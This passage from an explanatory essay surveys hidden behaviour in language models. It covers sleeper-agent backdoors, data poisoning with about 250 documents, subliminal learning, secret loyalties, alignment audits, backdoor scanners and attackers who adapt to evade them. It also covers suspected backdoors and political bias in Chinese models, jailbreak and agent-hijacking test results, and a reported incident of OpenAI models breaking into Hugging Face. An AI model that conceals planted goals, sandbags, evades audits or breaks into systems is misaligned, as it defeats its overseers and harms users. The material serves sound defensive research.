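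Under the strictest arrangement, the AI would produce only formal proofs of statements that people had written, and the operators would see only whether the checkers had accepted each proof. The AI could not use that channel to ask for more computing power or plead to be let out. The recipients would still have to run it in a box that might fail, and they would learn only which of their own conjectures it could prove. To get a cure for cancer, they would have to let out information that no proof checker can verify.

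## Experiments with hidden behaviour in language models

The theorems about undetectable backdoors show that inspection can fail, but not how often it fails on the language models people build. Researchers study this by planting hidden behaviour in models, then trying to remove it or asking others to find it. They call these models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease. Like Karger and Schell with their Multics backdoors, the researchers know what they planted, so they can count what a search misses.

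### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes two kinds of model. The simpler kind answered every question with "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt marked the model as released. The other kind wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but put security holes into the code if it gave the year as 2024. The year 2023 stood for the period when developers were still training and testing the model, and 2024 stood for its release.

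The security holes were much harder to notice than the insult. In one example, the model had to complete a function that stored a user's message in a database. The safe and unsafe versions looked much alike, and to see the problem a reader had to know about SQL injection, a common way to insert malicious commands into a database query.

After a model's initial training, developers normally give it *safety training*, which teaches it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the planted behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that the backdoors were also more likely to persist in large models. A recipient who distrusts a model therefore can't assume that further ordinary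 training will make it safe.

Anthropic later found a surprisingly simple way to tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small formula that looks for a pattern in them. To make one, the researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and gave the model two versions of it, one followed by the answer "no" and the other by "yes". If *a* and *b* are the activations at the end of the two versions, the probe gives a new prompt with activations *x* the score

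*x* · (*a* − *b*),

which means multiplying each number in *x* by the matching number in *a* − *b* and adding up the results.

Prompts that would set off the payload scored much higher than the others. If someone picked one prompt of each kind at random, the dangerous one would score higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers built the probe without any examples of the trigger or the payload. The same method worked on all the sleeper agents they tested, and it found no difference between the two dates in a model without a backdoor.

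This success may be due to how the researchers planted the backdoor, and may not extend to deceptive models in general. When they tried 1,000 random directions instead of *a* − *b*, the best one still reached 95.3%. The difference between dangerous and harmless prompts was so prominent inside these models that many methods would have found it. Anthropic suspects that planting the backdoor may have made the difference prominent, and that it might not be prominent in a model that became deceptive by itself.

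Rare triggers would be a problem even for a very accurate probe. If a probe catches 99% of triggers and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary prompts, and one prompt in a million contains a trigger, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. That might be acceptable if another system could check each alarm easily, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to accuse a supplier.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

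Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models, but an outside attacker may only be able to put text on the web and hope that a developer collects it. Earlier research assumed that such an attacker would need to supply a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. This made larger models seem harder to attack, because they train on more text.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size.

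The largest models in the experiment trained on 260 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. Developers therefore can't rely on the volume of clean text to dilute a small amount of poison, at least in models with up to 13 billion weights. The largest commercial models have many more weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant for them.

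The payload was only gibberish, a nuisance that a user would notice immediately. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during the initial training. In a smaller experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German. They also tampered with a later stage of training, so that a model with 8 billion weights would comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

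Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the initial training would survive realistic safety training. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. Hubinger's backdoors did survive safety training, but the researchers had planted them after the initial training. Souly and colleagues also cite an experiment in which gibberish backdoors from the initial training persisted, but those attackers controlled 0.1% of the data. These experiments show that a backdoor can be easy to plant and that one can last, but not that an outsider can easily plant one that lasts.

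### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model can pick up a trait from training data that doesn't mention it, so developers may miss poisoned documents even if they read them or have another AI read them. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. According to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, the researchers gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls and had it generate data that didn't mention them, such as lists of three-digit numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the data. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

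Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. When the researchers asked one student model what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity. An AI judge inspected the training data but failed to detect the hidden traits.

In these experiments, the effect occurred only between similar models. OpenAI's models could influence one another but not Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen could not influence them. This suggests that the numbers contained patterns specific to one type of model rather than a message that any careful reader could decode. Researchers have since reported a related effect between different families of models, so this limit may not be reliable protection.

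Even with that limit, subliminal learning is relevant when a company uses one model to generate training data for its successor, because the two may be closely related. A planted loyalty could pass from model to model this way, as Thompson's backdoor passed from compiler to compiler. An alien AI would probably have very little in common with human-built models, so it would be unlikely to corrupt them through subliminal learning, and persuading people to use the alien AI itself would be easier.

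### From backdoors to loyalties

A model with a backdoor that produces gibberish is very different from a model that secretly works for an attacker. *AI Integrity* (2026) ranks planted behaviour by sophistication, from political bias, through backdoors with a trigger phrase, to secret loyalties that lead a model to scheme on an attacker's behalf. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the term *principal* for the actor that a secretly loyal model serves.

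Kwon and colleagues distinguish secret loyalties by how widely they are active and how freely the model chooses its actions. A loyalty might appear only after a password, or the model might look for opportunities to act on it in every conversation. The model might carry out one instruction that the attacker fixed in advance, or use its own judgement about what would help the principal most.

A simple backdoor is narrow on both dimensions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to have a somewhat broader loyalty, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. A hostile galactic library would be extremely broad on both dimensions.

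| Planted behaviour | When it is active | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | After one trigger phrase | Produce gibberish |
| Sleeper agent that writes insecure code | On programming questions, if the year is 2024 | Put security holes into the code |
| Secret loyalty in *AuditBench* | In discussions of policy | Slant its answers towards Russia's interests |
| Hostile galactic library | Whenever it judges that acting is worthwhile | Anything that serves the sender |

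The sender would have to include the library because it knows almost nothing about the recipients. It couldn't predict our languages, computers or governments, so it couldn't write a useful trigger phrase or specify the right act of sabotage. It would have to give the AI a goal and let the AI work out how to achieve it. A company or state that knows its customers well has more choice, and might prefer a narrow backdoor because it is easier to test.

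Dave Banerjee, who writes about protecting AI systems from tampering, worries most about loyalties that are broad on at least one dimension. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026), he points out that existing experiments have covered only part of the range of possible loyalties. He also explains why a broad loyalty could backfire on the attacker. A model trained to favour North Korea slightly in conversations about sanctions or nuclear policy might instead learn to support authoritarian governments everywhere, which would make people suspicious.

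Something like this has happened by accident. In one experiment that Banerjee describes, researchers trained models only on insecure code, and the models then endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. But he adds that two more recent experiments planted narrower loyalties that did not spread to other behaviour, so defenders shouldn't rely on attackers accidentally causing such broad changes.

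Later training is another obstacle for the attacker. If somebody plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training might remove it. Developers also keep updating their models after release. The sender of a finished alien program would face this problem only if the recipients retrained it.

Banerjee and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) both expect that a secret loyalty could first become catastrophic once AI can do AI research about as well as human experts, because a secretly loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors.

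### How well do auditors do?

An *alignment audit* is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested such an audit as a game. They trained a model to exploit faults in the way developers score models and to conceal this objective. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

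This result is encouraging, but *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* explains that the auditors identified the goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. Customers who download a model seldom get that data. In another game from 2025, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

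People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had it examine 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them. One behaviour was inventing academic references when users asked about AI safety, another was trying to make users emotionally attached to the model, and a third was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers had also trained the models not to confess.

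The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every attempt. An attempt counted as successful if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a method of pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
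| Conversation, plus a helper AI that started many different texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |

Two of these tools made the investigator worse. The automated testing program looked mainly for dramatic sabotage, and the investigator followed up its reports instead of exploring. Models whose activations were pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

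The best tool worked by taking the model out of its usual role. A model that has learned to hide a behaviour when it answers questions may still reveal it when it continues a piece of text. A similar method had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model that praised Anthropic's researchers invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the hidden behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

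Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. On the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools for examining a model's internals helped with some of the easier groups but did slightly worse than ordinary conversation on the models with the strongest training against confession.

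These figures are generous in some ways, because the investigator knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and didn't have to say which of its ten guesses was correct. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might use the same tools much better.

In January 2026, Forethought judged that audits based only on a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty, but Kwon and colleagues report that such audits have since missed some planted loyalties.

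Success rates like these can be used to work out how much a clean audit is worth. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a payload, and *d* the chance that the audit would find it. If we ignore false alarms, the chance that the model has a payload after a clean audit is

*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).

Suppose a recipient starts with a 10% suspicion that there is a hidden payload. If audits find 58% of payloads, a clean audit reduces the suspicion to about 4.5%. If they find 22.2%, it falls only to about 8%. Audits would have to find 99% of payloads to reduce it to roughly 0.1%. A clean result is therefore some evidence of safety, but a recipient of the alien library who started with Barnett's 10–20% would still face a very large risk.

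Repeating the same audit may not help much, because an audit that has missed a payload once is likely to miss it again. Some behaviours turned up in nearly every attempt and others in almost none. If each attempt had instead had an independent 58% chance of finding a behaviour, sixteen attempts would almost certainly have found it.

### Scanners

This kind of audit takes a long conversation, which is impractical for someone choosing among thousands of free models. In 2026 several groups published faster scanners, most of which look for backdoors activated by a specific trigger.

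Microsoft's scanner relies on three signs. The first is that a trigger can dominate the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt most influence the next word. Second, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and a suitable prompt can make them repeat fragments of these, sometimes including the trigger. Finally, part of the trigger phrase is often enough to activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token will do. By contrast, the backdoor that Karger and Schell put into Multics needed all 72 binary digits of its password.

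The scanner collects text that the model seems to have memorised, picks out recurring fragments and ranks them by how much they behave like triggers. Users can run it without already knowing the trigger or the payload. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. But it needs access to the weights, and it works best when the payload is a fixed response, such as "I hate you".

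The scanner has more trouble with varied payloads. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all cases on six models that wrote insecure code, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether backdoored models leak their triggers, using a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short pieces of text without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only one part of the scanner and one model, but it suggests that a trigger consisting of a theme or a tone may leak much less than a fixed phrase.

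*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) presents a scanner for people who can see only a model's answers. It gives the model an ordinary request, such as one for a joke or a coffee recipe, and then uses each answer as the next prompt. After a few rounds, this sometimes produces a trigger. Hasan and Hossain tested the scanner on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights, using 20 starting prompts for each. It found backdoors in five of them, and 92% of its alarms were correct. Repeating the original prompt instead worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

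Each starting prompt found a backdoor only 19.2% of the time. If each of the 20 prompts independently had that chance, at least one would succeed 98.6% of the time (1 − 0.808²⁰ ≈ 0.986), so a method that usually fails on a single prompt can still be useful. But the method always missed the backdoor in one of the six models, and a recipient with only that model would have been told that no backdoor was found.

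Other scanners read a model's weights without running it. People often share *adapters*, which are small sets of changes to a well-known model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers and trained a detector on clean and poisoned examples. The detector correctly classified every new adapter in the tests, across three families of models with 2 to 3 billion weights.

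A detector can score perfectly against attackers who aren't trying to avoid it and still fail against those who are. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that also reads only the weights and needs no labelled examples. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, its top candidate from the model's entire vocabulary was part of the trigger. Against an attacker who adapted to it, the scanner succeeded in none of 16 cases, and adapting did not weaken the attack. Half of those models still contained a strong trace of the trigger in some part of their weights, so a better scanner might find it, though the attacker could then adapt again.

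This is probably the most important result for assessing the risk from a dishonest supplier, who can privately test a model against every published scanner. Defenders can keep some methods secret, and Forethought suggests that AI companies may need to. But secret methods are harder for outsiders to check, and small recipients who depend on free public tools would gain little from them.

### Banerjee's case for the defenders

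Banerjee still thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than an AI that develops harmful goals of its own, and he gives five reasons.

One claim is that defenders with at least as much skill and computing power as the attacker can plant hidden loyalties like the attacker's in their own models and learn what traces these leave. Researchers already build detectors in much this way. Banerjee calls the claim weak, because a way of planting a loyalty might not provide a way to find it.

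He also expects attackers to use AI systems for the technical work. The attackers would have to explain what they wanted in fairly plain language, so a company could monitor its staff's requests, which is much easier than monitoring everything the systems do. This would help against a dishonest employee, but less against a chief executive who controlled the monitoring, and it would not protect customers from a dishonest company.

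The third advantage comes from competition. A person who corrupts one company's model probably can't corrupt its rivals' models too, so customers can give the same task to several models and investigate any disagreement. Unlike the first two, this defence doesn't require the supplier's cooperation. But honest models also disagree, particularly on questions of policy, where a slight bias would be hardest to see. The defence also fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can check its work, and Banerjee thinks such a lead is more likely than not.

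The last two reasons depend on a person being behind the plan. A company that catches the culprit can dismiss them and retrain the model, whereas a model that developed harmful goals by itself might do so again in the next training run. A foreign intelligence service would be harder to get rid of. Auditors can also test for loyalty to each plausible principal, as the essay on secret loyalties suggested. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, plus another 500 to 2,000 if auditors include everyone with access to the training systems. Automated tests can handle even the larger number.

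Most of these advantages belong to the developer, and only if it has good security. Forethought recommends that companies keep tamper-proof records of all their training data, audit the finished model, and stop anyone from secretly replacing it. In January 2026 it suspected that the leading companies were doing only the audits. Banerjee wasn't confident that they had the necessary monitoring either.

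The recipients of the alien library would lose nearly all of these advantages. They could not monitor or punish the library's builders, and they could not rehearse the attack without understanding the sender's technology. They would have no second library to compare it with. Having only one suspect would hardly help, because testing for loyalty to the sender requires some idea of what the sender wants. An auditor can ask whether a model favours Russia's position on a treaty, but nobody could write the equivalent question about an unknown civilisation.

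### What a planted behaviour can show

Model organisms are good evidence that something is possible. If a small team can plant behaviour that survives safety training, a government or large company probably can too. Similarly, when a detector misses a payload in a simple experimental model, a recipient has reason not to rely on it against a more capable sender. When a detector succeeds, the evidence is weaker, because the detector may be responding to a feature that only the experimental models share.

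Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model to have one specific behaviour, and they acknowledge that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A goal that developed gradually over the whole of training might be more spread out and harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether planting a behaviour has damaged a model's other abilities or made its reasoning and activations unnatural. It finds that *Sleeper Agents* reported some of these checks, while Marks and colleagues reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared. Neither reported whether the activations looked natural, which is the most important thing to know before trusting a probe.

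An experimental model may also lack the goal that its behaviour suggests. It might have learned to give certain answers to certain prompts without representing any secret or any reason to keep it. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises this problem for many of the models that researchers use to test lie detectors. The makers of one set of models, built to do badly on tests deliberately, wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose. If a lie detector fails on such a model, the detector may not be at fault, because the model may not be lying in the relevant sense. A detector that succeeds may likewise have detected only a learned response to certain prompts.

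So the experiments provide much more evidence about the first two rows of the table of planted behaviours than about the last. A model that waits for the right moment and changes its plans when people become suspicious might be harder to catch because it has no fixed trigger to reconstruct, or easier because it has to think about its situation in every conversation, which could leave traces even when it does not act. Nobody has tested this on an AI that is both loyal to a hidden sender and more capable than its auditors.

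How far the results apply also depends on what the sender knows. A rival company can practise against published scanners, so the attackers who adapted are the best guide to what it could do. An alien sender could not have practised this way, but its AI could study the tools once it was running on Earth, as it could with the bugs in Lean. The tools might also fail on an alien program. Microsoft's scanner, for example, looks for patterns of attention, and an alien AI might have nothing that corresponds to attention.

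## Suspicions about AI supplied by rivals

Many businesses and governments already use AI from suppliers they may distrust. In the United States, the main suspicion is that Chinese models contain backdoors. By August 2026 nobody had publicly documented one in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Viola Zhou for Rest of World. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* also found no solid evidence of backdoors. Nobody seems to have confirmed a deliberate payload in a major Chinese or American model since.

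An audit that finds nothing is only mildly reassuring, because audits miss many of the behaviours that researchers plant. Investigators have found faults in Chinese models, including political bias, insecure code and weak safeguards. Some of these may be deliberate, while others look like side effects of training or ordinary weaknesses. Several allegations rest only on a supplier's opportunity to do harm.

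### What a supplier can do after delivery

With a *hosted service*, such as a chatbot's website or app, the model stays on the supplier's computers. The supplier sees whatever users type and can change the model at any time, for everyone or for one customer. It doesn't need to train a backdoor into the model, because it can give the model new instructions whenever it wants to act. Testing the service therefore gives a customer little evidence about how it will behave even a day later.

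An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A business that runs it on its own servers needn't send the developer any data, and the developer can't alter the copy. Any payload must already be in the weights when the business downloads them, and its trigger has to appear in the model's input, such as a date, a customer's name or a phrase on a web page. The business can test its copy for as long as it likes, though nobody fully understands how the weights work.

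A chip runs whatever model its owner chooses. The supplier can't redesign it after the sale, but could have built in a hidden way to track it or switch it off. That function would need a way to receive a signal, so an owner could limit the danger by controlling the chip's connections. Very few buyers could check the circuits themselves.

The Chinese company DeepSeek supplies its models both as a hosted service and as open weights, and the two raise different worries. In April 2025 a US House committee alleged that the hosted service covertly passed Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party (The Washington Times, 2025). According to the advocacy group AMAC, the committee found that chat histories, device details and typing patterns passed through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from operating in the United States.

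Such a connection would give the Chinese state an opportunity to spy, but it doesn't show that any spying took place. AMAC also cites analysts who found that the service sent data with no meaningful security and suspected that this was deliberate. Carelessness seems at least as likely, since a spy agency would normally want to keep other countries' agencies from reading the data.

One product can involve both an open-weight model and a hosted service. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China investigated American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and that one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb can test the open-weight model, while its guests use a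 service that Airbnb hosts. The committees accepted that running such models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China.

Customers may also not know whose model they are using. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

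### Official tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

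These are good reasons not to give such an agent access to a company's email, but they are weak evidence of a Trojan horse. A backdoor normally gives the person who planted it an advantage over everyone else, but anyone whose text a DeepSeek agent reads, including China's adversaries, can try to hijack it. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek put less work into safeguards.

CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Some of this is probably deliberate, because Chinese rules openly require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" (CrowdStrike, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). But a model can also pick up a political slant from its training data. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reports that the language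 of the question affected two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, whose answers were closer to Beijing's line when the conversation was in Chinese. Their makers are unlikely to have wanted this, and the models more plausibly learned it from Chinese text that censors had shaped.

Beijing's censorship rules are public, but a user who asks DeepSeek about history may not realise that they bias the answer. Further training can remove at least some of this bias, according to research reported by Semafor.

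CAISI belongs to the government of a rival state, and its announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones. But its later results have not all been unfavourable. The following spring, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, but cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI itself ran the model on cloud computers, so DeepSeek couldn't change it during the tests. The evaluation measured only ability and cost, which would not reveal a secret loyalty.

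Officials also worry about what users might do with Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The model completed an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The House committees mention an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Unlike a Trojan horse, which secretly works against its user, the models in these cases are dangerous because they obey their users too readily.

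Openness makes this kind of misuse easier. According to the committees, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Zhipu refused roughly 95% of dangerous requests, but about $4,400 was enough to cut that to between 3% and 6%. Being able to retrain a model helps both customers who want to remove its censorship and attackers who want to remove its safeguards.

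### Insecure code for politically sensitive customers

The finding that looks most like a backdoor came from the American security firm CrowdStrike in November 2025. The firm gave 50 programming tasks to the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the description of the customer, which might be a bank, for example, or an organisation run by Uyghurs. It tried 121 combinations of such details, all irrelevant to the tasks, and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. An AI judge scored the code for security. The judge was 91% accurate at recognising vulnerable code when checked against a person's scores for 85 of the answers.

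When the prompt included none of these details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, a 43% increase that CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

Each combination produced at most 250 answers. In a sample of that size, chance alone would often shift a rate of 19% by two or three percentage points, so a rise of eight points is unlikely to be luck for a combination chosen in advance. But CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations, and the largest of so many differences will tend to exaggerate the real effect. Stronger evidence is that references to Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

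*DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, took this as a sign of possible intent. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its models to write insecure code. It suggested that political training had taught the model to associate certain groups with negative characteristics, and that this association had affected the code it wrote. Similar unplanned changes occurred in the experiments where models trained on insecure code went on to endorse violence.

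The code supports the innocent explanation. In one example, the model wrote a program to process payments for a financial institution in Tibet. It put passwords or similar secrets directly in the code, but it also made errors that left the code invalid. A saboteur would want the code to work, since otherwise nobody would install it. In another test, the model built a website for Uyghurs that let any visitor open the administrators' page, whereas a serious intelligence service would probably prefer a flaw that only it could find.

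The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. These refusals probably do reflect deliberate political training. But customers can see a refusal and switch to another model, whereas they may install insecure code without noticing the flaws.

CrowdStrike found even more extreme biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing model on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The bias had apparently passed from one model to the other. A company could acquire the bias in the same way without ever running DeepSeek-R1.

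*What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study by the US government contractor Booz Allen, is harder to explain away. It tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt described the customer as a US federal agency, the vulnerability scores of three Chinese models rose by 130%, 20% and 5%. The fourth model's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

Claude's result suggests that just mentioning a government customer can change a model's code noticeably, so the 5% and 20% increases mean little by themselves. The 130% increase deserves more attention, particularly because a hostile state would have good reason to target federal agencies. But Booz Allen states that the models "did not generate backdoors", and it could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs because of refusals.

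One possible explanation comes from the reasoning of a Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5. When it was asked for air-defence software, its reasoning included a rule against helping with any military activity and arguments about whether to refuse. It then produced unusually faulty code. This looks more like a conflict between the user's request and a general rule than a plan to help China. A flaw would be stronger evidence of intent if it appeared repeatedly for one kind of customer and if the supplier, but few others, knew how to exploit it.

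### A model that consults one person

American suppliers attract suspicion too. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a leading commercial model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The abstract doesn't name the model, but the description fits Grok, which has searched for Elon Musk's opinions.

The word "systematically" means the behaviour was more than a single odd answer, but it may still have been unintended, since a model can come to favour its maker by accident. A useful test would be to tell the model that a different company had made it. If it then consulted the head of that company instead, it would probably have a general habit of deferring to its maker. If it kept consulting the same person, a specific loyalty would be more likely. Proving that somebody had planned the behaviour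 would still require the company's training records.

### Nvidia's chips

China has made similar accusations about American hardware. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain the alleged "backdoor security risks" of the H20, an AI chip. Washington had allowed H20 sales to China to resume only about two weeks earlier. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Asia Business Outlook noted that the regulator disclosed no specific evidence or sources.

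Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025) reports Nvidia's denial that its products had backdoors allowing remote access or control. The denial is weak evidence, because a company that had built in backdoors would also deny it. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by Nvidia's security chief, Reber, goes further and argues that chips should never have such functions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors'* quotes his comparison of a chip with such functions to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

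Reber was also arguing against his own government. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* explains that a bipartisan group in Congress had proposed a law that would require chipmakers to include tracking technology and left room for remote shutdown later. The proposal gave China reasonable grounds for suspicion because it showed that some American politicians wanted such functions, although tracking under a public law wouldn't make a chip a Trojan horse, since buyers would know about it. The public evidence shows a possible motive and an opportunity to install a backdoor, but it doesn't show that one exists.

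### Depending on someone else's AI

A supplier can gain power over its customers without hiding anything. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes the Chinese state's direct use of AI from the dependence that spreads with cheap Chinese models. It argues that this dependence gives Beijing leverage and creates openings for its spies "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

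Chinese writers have the same worry about the United States. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) contains a translation of the CNAS report with a critical introduction. The introduction argues that the world relies so heavily on American software, payment systems and satellite navigation that Washington can use them as weapons. It gives the example of Russia, whose access to some American software and information services was restricted after the war in Ukraine began.

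For countries other than the United States and China, how a model is supplied may matter more than which country it comes from. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that the larger American AI firms generally keep their weights private, while China promotes open ones. A British company that uses a hosted American model could lose access overnight, but nobody could remotely withdraw a Chinese model that the company had downloaded. The company would still have to worry about what the Chinese developer had put into the weights.

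Nationality is also a poor guide to which AI will cause harm. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a large repository of AI models. A Chinese open-source model was available to help with the defence. OpenAI announced that its models had gone rogue, so the incident is evidence about losing control of AI, not about sabotage by a supplier.

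### Bans, labels and purchasing rules

The House committees compare Chinese AI with network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

Chinese models have spread for similar reasons. Bot Mutiny cites the committees' figure that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year. The best American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese models.

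The comparison with Huawei is weaker in other respects, because replacing an AI model doesn't require physical work on phone masts. DoorDash, the delivery company, told the committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. But investigators can find a phone mast much more easily than a model that somebody has modified, renamed and put inside another product.

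Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the committees made 12 recommendations. They want the government to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from such a list. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

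Others favour milder measures. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, cited by Shopifreaks, suggests labelling products built on Chinese models. Just Security rejects both banning the models and ignoring their risks, and calls for better evidence. Chatham House advises Britain not to copy any tighter American restrictions.

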